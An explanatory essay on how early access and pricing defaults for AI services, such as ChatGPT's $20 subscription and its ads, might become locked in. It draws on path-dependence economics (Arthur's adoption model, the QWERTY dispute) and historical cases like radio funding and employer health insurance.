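# Early access and pricing defaults for AI systems, and which of them may become impossible to reverse

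## What access and pricing defaults are, and what it means to be locked in

An access default determines who can use an AI system, and how, unless someone changes it. A pricing default is the price and funding arrangement that users come to treat as normal, such as a free service with advertising or a flat monthly fee. Companies set most of these defaults and governments set a few. Some will be easy to change later and others will not, and this may depend little on how carefully they were chosen.

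One example of a pricing default is the $20 a month that OpenAI set for a ChatGPT subscription. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained where the figure came from in *Inside ChatGPT*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rachitsky. Demand kept knocking the service offline, and OpenAI needed to launch subscriptions quickly. Turley posted a Google Form on Discord with the four questions of a Van Westendorp survey, a standard pricing survey that asks people at what prices a product would seem suspiciously cheap, a bargain, expensive, and out of the question. OpenAI had been debating a slightly higher price but settled on $20, which many other companies then copied. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison excerpted, Turley wonders whether the choice wiped out a good deal of market value.

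OpenAI could change its $20 price tomorrow, but that would not change what competitors charge or what subscribers think an AI subscription ought to cost. What it would take to undo the choice therefore depends on whether one means the company's price, the industry's habit or the customer's expectation. The terms for distinguishing these come mostly from economic history.

### Five ways to reach a model

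People reach AI systems through five main channels, and the channels differ in who sets the terms and who pays.

- In a free app, the company sets the terms and carries the cost, and may recover part of it from advertisers; according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ads help to fund both the free version and Go, a low-cost plan.
- With a subscription, the company sets a flat fee and a usage allowance, and the user or an employer pays; the three ChatGPT Pro plans in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* cost $100, $200 and $500 a month.
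- Through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model, the company sets a price per token (a unit of text, often part of a word), the software's maker pays it, and that maker decides what to charge the people at the far end.
- With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters and sets terms once, in a licence, after which anyone who runs the model pays for the hardware.
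- In a restricted programme, the company or a government decides which users, organisations or countries qualify, and those who qualify usually pay.

The channel also determines which model a person gets. In August 2026, according to Newsring's *OpenAI anunță schimbări șocante* (2026), free ChatGPT accounts could use only the smallest GPT-5.6 model, while the two stronger ones required a subscription or the API.

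A developer can change its access channel from one model to the next. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, built an index of how closely a language model resembles a public good, and scored OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 0.86 and its GPT-4 (2023) at 0.37. The index gives equal weight to spare capacity, ease of access and side effects on society, and uses rough proxies for all three, so the size of the drop means little. The direction is clear, because OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-4.

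### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses the width of railway track as a standard case in *Path Dependence*. More than half of the world's railways run on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. A rival team for the same contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers since have favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's, so explaining today's standard requires knowing that his team won the contract.

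Lock-in is a state that is unlikely to change because leaving it would be a greater burden than the people able to change it will accept. A default can become stuck because leaving it is too hard or because the people able to change it have too little reason to. Even a change that would burden society very little may never happen if the people who would have to make it gain nothing from it.

Path dependence concerns how a state came about, and lock-in concerns how hard it is to leave. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. A price set entirely because of a survey form may be easy to change. Old machinery can lock in its owner without any historical accident, because running it costs less than replacing it, but that kind of lock-in ends when the machinery wears out. Railway track gauge outlasted all of its original equipment because new wheels had to fit old rails and new rails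 had to fit old wheels. The economist Brian Arthur modeled how a small early lead can become locked in this way, and the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard concerns the same process.

Neither definition implies that the outcome is bad. To help assess the outcome, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In each, people choose one of the available options, and their choice shapes what they can do later. The degree depends on whether another option had a greater net benefit to society, discounted to the date of the choice, and whether anyone knew that.

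In first-degree path dependence, a choice persists but does no harm, because no other option would have yielded more. For example, a factory owner chooses a system for powering the machinery, knowing that the plant will use it for decades and taking that into account.

Second-degree path dependence involves an error that nobody could have foreseen. Early railway builders mostly wanted to serve local traffic, and regions chose different gauges. When long-distance traffic grew, the breaks between gauges became expensive. Puffert attributes this to the builders' natural inability to predict how networks and technology would develop, and cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's tracks. People may regret the outcome, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient, given what the builders knew.

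Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error that persists even though somebody knew, or now knows, of a better and feasible course. The small coal wagon of British railways is the nearest thing to a clear case. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent, with a return to society of about 24 percent a year. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The savings would also have come only after the railways replaced a large share of the fleet. The small wagons survived until the state nationalised the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War.

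Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors of this sort are rare. They argue that when a better path is known and feasible, those who stand to gain will pay to reach it. For example, the owner of a superior technology can sell below cost at first and recover the loss once the technology has spread. If organising the switch would cost more than it would bring, they hold that no better option exists. The coal wagons count against this argument but don't refute it, because Scott did not estimate what changing the law would have cost. Puffert answers that if even this case doesn't qualify as an avoidable error, economists should stop treating second-degree cases as unimportant. That seems right, at least for anyone more interested in how a default will turn out than in whom to blame for it.

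The degree depends heavily on who knew what, and when. Liebowitz and Margolis show this with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. If the two had been equally good, the victory of VHS would have been harmless. If Betamax had turned out better only later, the error would have been unforeseeable. If most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start without knowing that others did too, the error would have been avoidable. They conclude that VHS won because its tapes ran longer, which buyers wanted. Grading an AI default in the same way would require knowing what a company's staff understood when they set it.

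The three degrees grade the total benefit but leave out who receives it, a limitation that matters a good deal for access and pricing. If OpenAI had charged $25, much of the difference would have moved from subscribers to OpenAI, and Turley's regret is about that share. Puffert makes the general point that the scheme leaves out winners and losers, yet many disputes over who may use AI, and at whose expense, are about them.

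### Four things that can be locked in

"Lock-in" can apply to a customer, a market, a public norm or law, or the long-term course of society, and evidence that one of these is locked in is not evidence that another is.

A customer's lock-in depends on switching costs, which are the money, time, data or skill the customer loses by moving to another supplier. A company that has built its software around one model may face high switching costs even while new buyers choose freely among a dozen rivals.

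A market is locked in when no buyer gains by switching alone. Puffert gives the example of farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the insects, so the method works only if the whole neighbourhood adopts it. For language models, Zhang and Zhang describe a loop in which more users supply more data, which attracts more users. They also note that rapid technical progress can prevent any stable dominance, which makes lock-in harder to establish than the loop alone would suggest.

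Norms and laws persist for a different reason. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that shared experience teaches people what to expect of each other, which lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. Each person then has reason to keep to the convention as long as the others do. An opt-out default, under which a company assumes consent until a person refuses, could take hold this way, first as common practice and later as law.

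A default has to meet a far higher bar to change the long-term course of society. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill counts an effect as doing so only if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes civilisation's value.

### How hard a default is to undo

Four levels of reversibility cover the cases.

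A default is reversible by announcement if whoever set it can change it by saying so. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched its $500 plan and said that it would halve the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). After subscribers complained, an OpenAI executive posted on X on 29 October that the company was doubling the limits on all Pro plans and that usage on the $200 plan would stay the same (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). The plan's price stayed at $200 throughout, but halving the usage would in effect have doubled it. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact allowances, so subscribers cannot easily tell what a unit of use costs them.

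A default is reversible at a cost if one person or organisation could change it alone by paying enough. Spain could change its tracks this way, and a company could rewrite its software to work with another supplier.

It is reversible only by coordinated or legal action if no one can usefully move alone. Britain's coal wagons belong here.

A default is irreversible if no payment or law would restore the earlier state. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights and other people have copied them, the developer cannot recall the copies.

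Where a default falls on this scale depends on who is trying to change it. OpenAI could reverse its own cut with a post, while a subscriber could only complain or leave. Defaults also usually become harder to reverse over time, as more people build on them. Changing a default does not undo its past effects. A company can stop training on conversations in a day, but its existing models were already trained on them.

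A price level, a funding model and a norm about price can therefore differ in how hard they are to reverse, even within one product. The price level is the easiest to change. OpenAI can change its $20 price by announcement, though it may lose subscribers.

The funding model is harder to reverse. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and by the end of August ads had reached the Free and Go plans (Pogorelec, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). Between those dates, OpenAI removed the cap on text messages for free accounts but kept limits on images and voice (Bonifacic, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, 2026). OpenAI could switch the ads off as quickly as it switched them on, but it would then have to replace the income, bring back the message cap or absorb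 the loss. The cost of removing the ads therefore rises with the number of people who use the free service.

If people come to believe that chatting with an AI system should be free, or that a good one costs about $20, a company that departs from that norm alone risks losing customers to rivals that keep to it. It is uncertain how firmly people hold such beliefs about AI. The October reversal shows only how subscribers to one expensive plan reacted to one cut. But if people do hold them firmly, the norm would be hard to change. Competitors can arrive at a common price by copying one another, as they did with the $20, but competition law generally forbids them to agree on a new one.

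## How an early lead becomes self-reinforcing

Once several AI companies charged about $20 a month, the next one had a reason to charge the same, and each company that did so gave the one after it a slightly stronger reason. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each new adopter makes a product or practice more attractive to the next. Brian Arthur analyzed its consequences with a model simple enough to check by hand, which he circulated as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

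### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each person picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B, and they come in random order. A technology's worth to a newcomer is the newcomer's own taste for it plus a bonus for each person who has already adopted it.

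| | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The letters a and b stand for taste. Type R prefers A, so aR is greater than bR, and type S prefers B, so bS is greater than aS. The bonus per earlier adopter is r for type R and s for type S.

A newcomer of type S chooses A when aS + s × nA is greater than bS + s × nB. Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

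nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

Suppose S values A at 3 and B at 5, and gains 0.1 from each earlier adopter of the product it chooses. S then chooses A once A leads by more than (5 − 3) / 0.1 = 20 adopters. If A has 60 adopters and B has 39, for example, A is worth 3 + 6 = 9 to S and B is worth 5 + 3.9 = 8.9. From then on both types choose A and each new adopter widens its lead, though half of the newcomers still like B better. If R's tastes are the mirror image, with A at 5 and B at 3, B takes the market once it leads by more than 20.

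Until one technology gets that far ahead, each R adds one to A's lead and each S takes one away, so the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Sooner or later it passes 20 in one direction, which in this example takes a little over 400 arrivals on average. If ten million people eventually adopt, the order in which the first few hundred adopters' old machines broke down determines what everyone else will use.

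An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but could only give odds on which one. If R valued A at 6 instead of 5, B would need a lead of more than 30 to win R over, and A's chance of winning would rise from a half to about three in five. B would still win about two times in five, although the average person would get less from it than from A.

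Under constant or diminishing returns, the order of arrival has no lasting effect on market shares. Without the bonus, when r and s are zero, R always chooses A and S always chooses B. A's lead still varies at random, but it grows far more slowly than the market. After 10,000 arrivals, one technology typically leads by about 100 adopters, which leaves A's share within about half a percentage point of 50 percent. If each earlier adopter makes a technology less attractive, the split is even more stable. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. With a penalty of 0.1 per earlier adopter, type R switches to B once A leads by more than 20, and the lead shrinks again.

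By the same arithmetic, the subsidy needed to undo a lead grows with the lead. When A leads by 30, S prefers it by 1, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per person would bring S (though not R) back to B. When A leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 98. Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has tipped. He adds that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance, like road and rail freight, will struggle to set the right subsidy, because a small one achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the other technology.

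To keep his model simple, Arthur assumed that nobody owns A or B or sets its price, that nobody can wait, and that nobody guesses what later arrivals will do. He expected such guesses to make lock-in worse, since people may choose a technology merely because they expect it to win.

The model also assumes that the bonus never stops growing, and this assumption matters most for AI. If the bonus stopped at 1, S would get at most 4 from A and at least 5 from B. S would never switch, so the two technologies would share the market, a case Arthur recognised. Showing some benefit from having more adopters is therefore not enough to predict lock-in. The benefit has to be large compared with differences in taste and keep growing for long enough.

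Early luck can also fix market shares without producing a monopoly. Paul Pierson illustrates this in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red settles so that later draws barely change it, but it may settle anywhere between almost none and almost all. For a market with several large AI suppliers, the urn may be a better guide than Arthur's winner-takes-all model.

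### Where increasing returns come from

Pierson summarizes Arthur's four sources of increasing returns as high fixed costs, learning, coordination with other users, and expectations. They apply to AI services to very different degrees.

Fixed costs most clearly favor an early leader. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so a supplier with more users has a lower training cost per user. But each answer also takes computing power, and when capacity runs short, returns diminish because each new user makes the service worse for everyone else. This happened during the weeks Turley described, when demand kept knocking ChatGPT offline.

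Users get better at a tool by using it, which makes it harder for them to switch, and suppliers can use data from users to improve the tool. The data loop that Zhang and Zhang describe works only while more data keeps improving the model. If another million conversations add little to a model that has already learned from a billion, the advantage from data is limited and rivals can survive.

Coordination effects are strongest for products such as the telephone, which is useless if only one person has one. A chatbot is useful to a single user, so this kind of network effect is probably weak for consumer chat. Complementary products are more likely to reinforce an early lead. Developers write software for the API that most customers use, consultants and training courses follow, and the next customer finds more help available for that supplier than for its rivals. This effect is weaker the more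 easily developers can switch their software to another model.

Expectations about whether a supplier will survive matter most to large buyers. A bank that rebuilds its procedures around one model wants a supplier that will still exist in five years, so a supplier that is widely expected to last attracts more of these buyers, which helps it last.

The model can also describe pricing defaults if suppliers take the place of the adopters. Each company that offers a free version makes it harder for the next one to charge, because users can compare offers. How well this analogy holds for AI is unknown, but it would explain how a price could persist across an industry with no dominant company.

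Fast technical progress can break a product's lock-in. Suppose A leads by 30 and has locked in the market, and B's maker then releases a version worth 10 more to everyone. Everyone would now choose B, because R would need A to lead by more than 80 to choose it, and S would need a lead of more than 120. A lead protects a product only against rivals' improvements that are worth less than the lead, and AI suppliers have often released large improvements within months of each other. Progress doesn't break the lock-in of a pricing norm in the same way, because a better model can be sold at the same $20.

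### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous evidence that the process in Arthur's model happens in practice is the layout of the typewriter keyboard, as told by the economic historian Paul David in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The American inventor Christopher Sholes spent about six years improving his machine, and during that time he rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over the manufacture. Sales were slow, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals then brought out machines that had no typebars to jam. Some had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

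David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Changing a machine's layout was cheaper than retraining typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another office.

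David also claimed that the wrong layout won. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1936. Almost nobody switched to it, even though US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that typists retrained on it repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis could not find the Navy study in the Navy Library, the Library of Congress or the National Archives, and eventually got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they made the same case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

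In the Navy study, 14 typists spent 83 hours learning the Dvorak layout and went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 had further training on QWERTY, starting from 29 words a minute, and gained 28 percent. But the Navy's report compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised their starting speed and lowered their final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose either group. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the layout himself, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

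Strong's own trial, for the US General Services Administration, came out in 1956. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept practising alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training. With ten people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a Dvorak advantage of a few percent. But it is enough to refute the claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days, since the typists took more than 100 hours to regain their old speed.

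Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that typewriter makers could have moved away from QWERTY if it had been a bad standard. Manufacturers ran placement services for typists as late as 1923, so a company with a better keyboard could have trained typists and found them jobs. QWERTY also faced competition. Newspapers of the time reported many typing contests, although popular histories attribute QWERTY's victory to a single one in Cincinnati in 1888, supposedly won by the only touch typist in the world. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

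Liebowitz and Margolis make the general argument by recasting one of Arthur's numerical examples as a choice between two towns. The first firm to arrive earns 10 in town A and 4 in town B, so it picks A, and later firms follow. But if every firm's earnings rise as others arrive, B is the better town for all of them once more than 30 have settled, so Arthur's example ends with the firms in the wrong town. Liebowitz and Margolis add landowners, who can charge rent later and so can afford to pay early arrivals to come. With 100 firms expected, the owner of town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, against 1,450 for the owner of town A, so B's owner can outbid A's and still make money.

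The argument depends on an owner who can foresee the growth, finance the early losses and collect the later gains. AI suppliers fit that description fairly well, because they own their models and can offer free use for years. But nobody owns a pricing norm, so a company that spent heavily on persuading people to pay for AI without advertising would share the benefit with every rival that charges. The way out that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is therefore much more available for products than for pricing defaults.

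David answered his critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied that this reasoning is circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because someone would profit by correcting any failure. The most profitable choice for one company, given what the others are doing, may not be the best for everyone together. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall entirely on those who doubt that the market chose well. His point about the logic is fair, but it does not make the Navy's figures reliable, and without them he had little evidence that QWERTY was costing anyone much.

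The most recent contribution, Craig Galbraith and Neil Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), weakens the idea that the layout was an accident. It argues that Sholes arranged the letters so that neighbouring typebars rarely struck one after the other. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* in QWERTY uses neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for the Dvorak layout on the same machine. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machines of the 1870s, but it explains less about why people still use the layout on machines without typebars.

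Galbraith and Kay point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, but that hardly anyone does. The machinery therefore can't be what keeps QWERTY in place, but typists' training still could be, since a person who switches must spend perhaps 100 hours relearning for a gain of a few percent at best.

A laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also produced evidence against David's argument. Participants never stuck with an inferior product, and Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as quoted in Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But laboratory participants don't have years of training or custom-built software to abandon.

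The dispute settled that the keyboard is not an example of a large, avoidable loss, and economists who still cite it as one are wrong. It left open whether another layout could have won if touch typists had started on another machine. France may offer a hint that one could have. Galbraith and Kay report that the Adler typewriter sold there had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and the AZERTY layout by 1911, and that nobody has found a record of the change. The French still type on AZERTY more than a century later, apparently without much harm, though the reasons for the choice are lost. The dispute also left open how often other markets lock in to something worse, which a single case could not show.

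### Laws and institutions

All the ways out of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe depend on owners, investors and buyers. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that less was known about lock-in outside markets. Pierson argues that political institutions have all four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns. They are expensive to set up, people learn to work within them, each person's plans depend on others following the same rules, and everyone acts on the expectation that the rules will last.

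Rules also give some people a reason to defend them. Pierson cites the economic historian Douglass North, who observed that where the rules reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates. Anyone who later tries to change those rules faces opposition from pirates who have ships, skills and incomes to lose. A group that gains power under a set of rules can also use that power to change other rules in its favour, which a company with satisfied customers generally cannot do.

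Bad choices are also harder to correct in politics than in markets. An employee with a bad boss and poor pay can look for another job alone and enjoys the benefit if the search succeeds, while a voter who dislikes a law needs a majority to change it and will live under the same law whether or not they study it. Pierson adds that governments face less competition than firms and learn less from their mistakes, that politicians seldom look far beyond the next election, and that many constitutions deliberately make change difficult. An investor also cannot patent a good law and profit from it, as the owner of a good technology can.

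Britain's small coal wagons fit this account well, because regulation and the collieries that owned them protected them after they had outlived their usefulness. Pierson gives reasons to expect such cases but does not count them, and legislatures do sometimes repeal rules that benefit powerful groups.

An access default may be harder to undo as a law than as company policy. A company that admits only approved users to a model can drop the requirement with an announcement. If a government makes approval a legal duty, there will soon be officials who grant approvals, firms that prepare applications, and approved users who are glad that their competitors lack access. Each will have a reason to keep the rule after the original danger has passed. The difficulty of repeal may be acceptable when the danger is lasting, but a legislature should know about it before passing the law.

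### Telling lock-in from popularity

ChatGPT could keep most of its users for ten years just by remaining the product they like best, without any lock-in. Long life and a large market share are therefore weak evidence of lock-in. An accidental beginning is also weak evidence, since a price chosen in a hurry may happen to be a good one.

David sets a stricter standard for path dependence. A historian must show that several workable paths were available, that each would have lasted once people had started down it, and that whatever decided between them had little to do with the consequences that matter now. To also claim a market failure, the historian must show that increasing returns kept prices from leading people to the better path. The $20 subscription meets part of the standard, since Turley chose it with a survey form while trying to keep a service online. No one knows whether the industry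 would have copied $15 or $30 as closely.

The most useful evidence would compare what new and existing customers do when a better or cheaper product arrives. If both groups choose the new product, the default was merely popular. If new customers choose it while existing ones stay, the existing ones face switching costs, but the market is still open. If even new customers choose the established product because everyone else uses it, despite saying they would prefer the rival, the market is locked in. Companies hold most of the data for this comparison, and a competition authority could ask for it.

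Researchers would also have to identify the source of the increasing returns and show that it is still operating. For the data loop, they would have to measure how much a model improves when its supplier trains it on more users' conversations, and whether the improvement has levelled off. For complementary products, they would have to count the programs that work with only one supplier's API.

Comparing countries where the defaults began differently could help show whether early defaults last. Suppose that people in one country first met AI as a free service with advertising, and people in a similar country first met it through a paid subscription. If their habits still differed ten years later, with the same products on sale in both countries, the early default would be the likely cause. If their habits converged, it would be hard to argue that the early default had locked anyone in.

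None of these tests will explain a default that persists because the people who can change it profit from it. Evidence for that has to come from the supplier's accounts. For ads on a free tier, the relevant figure is the income the company would lose by removing them, compared with what it could earn from the users who would then pay.

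## Prices and access rules that lasted, and ones that were reversed

Radio comes close to an ideal cross-country test of whether early defaults last. In 1922 Britain and the United States had the same new technology and the same problem. Anyone with a receiver could listen, and broadcasters had no way to charge them. The United States came to fund broadcasting through advertising, and Britain through a licence fee. A century later, most American stations still sell advertising, and British households still pay for the BBC.

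American health insurance through the employer and flat-rate internet access are two other early arrangements that lasted. Three more, unlimited mobile data, free newspaper websites, and Facebook's free internet service in India, were reversed or met strong opposition. For all six, the questions are what people chose and why, what reinforced the choice, who tried to change it, and what happened.

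### Advertising or a licence fee

According to Susan Smulyan's *Selling Radio* (1994), nobody knew how a broadcaster could make money when the first American station opened in 1920. In February 1922 the telephone company AT&T announced that it would sell time on a New York station, and the first paid programme, ten minutes for a real estate company, aired on 28 August. AT&T at first claimed that its patents gave it a monopoly on radio advertising, but according to United States Early Radio History, an industry settlement in 1923 opened the business to other stations.

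Even advertisers doubted that radio advertising would work, and Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, called it inconceivable that the country would let radio drown in "advertising chatter". But listeners wanted national programmes, which the networks delivered over expensive rented telephone wires. Smulyan argues that the networks turned to advertising largely to pay for those wires. People also proposed other ways to fund radio. According to Nieman Lab, the judges of a magazine contest in the 1920s gave their prize to a plan for a federal radio tax, which Hoover and the head of the broadcasters' association both dismissed.

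Advertising money then strengthened the networks. NBC's income from it rose from $20 million in 1930 to $25.9 million in 1931, during the Depression, and CBS's rose from $8.6 million to $11.6 million. The Federal Radio Commission, which Congress had set up in 1927, reassigned frequencies in a way that favoured commercial stations. Educational stations had to buy costly equipment to comply, and they had to argue their case against better-financed rivals. The number of educational stations fell from 121 in the mid-1920s to 53 in 1931.

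Educators led the opposition with very little money; the association of college stations spent $46.97 in 1929. Newspapers joined because they were losing advertisers to radio, whose share of American advertising spending rose from 1.4 percent in 1928 to 12.3 percent in 1935. The opponents wanted different remedies and seldom worked together. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed to cancel all broadcasting licences and reserve a quarter of the frequencies for nonprofit stations. The broadcasters lobbied together against the plan, and Congress avoided a vote by asking the new Federal Communications Commission to study the question.

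Britain's choice rested partly on a misreading of events in America. *Marconi Proposes* (Prosser, 2018) traces the misreading to F. J. Brown, a Post Office official who returned from the United States in March 1922 with the text of a speech by Hoover. Hoover had warned of "frantic chaos" if millions of people used radio as a telephone, and British officials applied the warning to broadcasting. By the end of April they had decided to ban advertising. In May Sir Henry Norman, the MP who chaired the responsible committee, told readers of *The Times* that American stations already broadcast a mass of advertising. Those stations carried little or none, and AT&T did not air its first paid programme until three months later.

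The ban ruled out one source of money but did not replace it. On 18 May the Post Office called in the wireless manufacturers. Godfrey Isaacs of the Marconi company told them that each station would cost at least £50 a day to run, and that sales of receivers would not cover this for ever. He proposed a single company, owned by the manufacturers, to run all the stations, and this became the BBC. Hugo Hirst of the British firm General Electric then suggested, as only an idea, that the broadcaster might have some of the 10 shillings that the Post Office charged for a receiving licence. Britain had always required a licence for each receiver, as the magazine Radio Broadcast explained, so there was already a way to collect the money. A week later the six largest firms met to plan the company. On a surviving copy of the agenda, someone wrote "Leave alone for present" beside the item on advertising.

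These histories partly meet David's standard for path dependence. Both ways of paying worked, both lasted, and a misquoted speech influenced the choice between them. The speech may have mattered less than Prosser suggests, since the Post Office already controlled who could transmit and already collected a fee, and might have kept advertising out anyway. Neither history shows that a country ended up with the worse system.

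The BBC's licence fee has survived several challenges. Parliament allowed advertising to pay for a second television service from 1955 but did not change the BBC's funding. According to The National Archives' *Committee on Financing the BBC*, the Home Secretary appointed a committee under Professor Alan Peacock in March 1985 to assess advertising on the BBC. The committee reported in July 1986 that the licence fee was far from perfect but that there was no realistic alternative.

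Households that stop paying now threaten the fee. S&P Global (2026) counts 23.3 million licences, which is 539,000 fewer than a year earlier and covers about 82 percent of households. At £180 each, the lost licences would have brought in about £97 million a year. The BBC blames rules written for live television, since people can now watch a great deal without a licence. Its charter expires at the end of 2027. Hibbs (2026), in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, reports that more than 600,000 people have signed a petition against one proposal, to make subscribers to streaming services pay the fee too. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the government had not made a decision.

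In evidence the UK Parliament published in 2022, BBC chairman Richard Sharp warned that a new funding model could have irreversible consequences. He had an interest in urging caution, but the history of American broadcasting supports him on one point. A broadcaster that starts selling advertising acquires advertisers, sales staff and a budget that depends on them, which would make it hard to stop.

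### Health insurance through the employer

Fewer than one in ten Americans had health insurance in 1940, according to the Richmond Fed. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board controlled wages but did not count employer-paid health premiums as wages. Companies short of workers therefore offered insurance in place of higher pay. Tax policy from 1943, and then the tax code of 1954, let employees exclude that insurance from their taxable income.

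Employer insurance also had a real advantage over individual insurance, which attracts people who expect to fall ill (economists call this adverse selection). Workers join a company for other reasons, so they are cheaper to insure as a group. Coverage was already growing before the war, and some of its later growth would have happened without a tax break. *The Importance of Group Coverage*, which uses data from 1953 and 1958, suggests that the 1954 rule added to the growth, particularly among union members.

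Cannon (2022) disputes the wartime story in *End the Tax Exclusion for Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance*, arguing that the exclusion is about as old as the income tax and older than modern health insurance. Cannon works for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, and wants Congress to abolish the exclusion. If he is right about the dates, the wage controls only made an older rule important. On either account, the people who made the rule were not trying to decide how Americans would pay for medical care.

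Suppose taxes take 30 cents of each extra dollar a worker earns. If the employer spends $10,000 on insurance, the worker gets $10,000 of insurance. If the employer pays the $10,000 as salary instead, the worker has $7,000 left to buy a policy, probably at a worse price than a group would get. An employer that drops its insurance on its own therefore makes its staff worse off. Only Congress can change the tax rules for everyone.

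The exclusion cost the government $164 billion in revenue in fiscal year 2014, according to Tax Notes, and about $260 billion in 2017, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. Cannon's own institute estimates the cost at $352 billion for 2022. These estimates may not count the same taxes, so they are weak evidence of how fast the cost has grown.

Many economists object that the tax exclusion for employer health insurance gives most to people with high incomes and encourages wasteful spending. In 2010 Congress passed a measure milder than repeal, a 40 percent tax on the most expensive employer plans. Unions and employers opposed it. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in December 2019, before it took effect.

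Pierson's account of beneficiaries would predict this opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, calls the arrangement the backbone of American health insurance. Workers also have a reason to defend it. Many stay in jobs they would like to leave because they fear that the insurance they could buy on their own would be worse, and according to The Incidental Economist, they are probably right. Reformers who promised to free them to leave would first have to persuade them to give up the only good policy they can get.

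### Flat-rate internet access

Until December 1996, the standard plan at America Online (AOL), the world's largest online service, cost $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each further hour (Southeast Missourian, 1996). On 29 October 1996, AOL announced unlimited access for $19.95 a month (CNNfn, *AOL*, 1996). The new plan was cheaper for anyone who spent more than about 8.4 hours a month online, and it cut the monthly bill for an hour a day from about $84 to $19.95. Smith (2020), in *The Original Internet Bottleneck*, attributes the change to competition from AT&T, which had started selling internet access.

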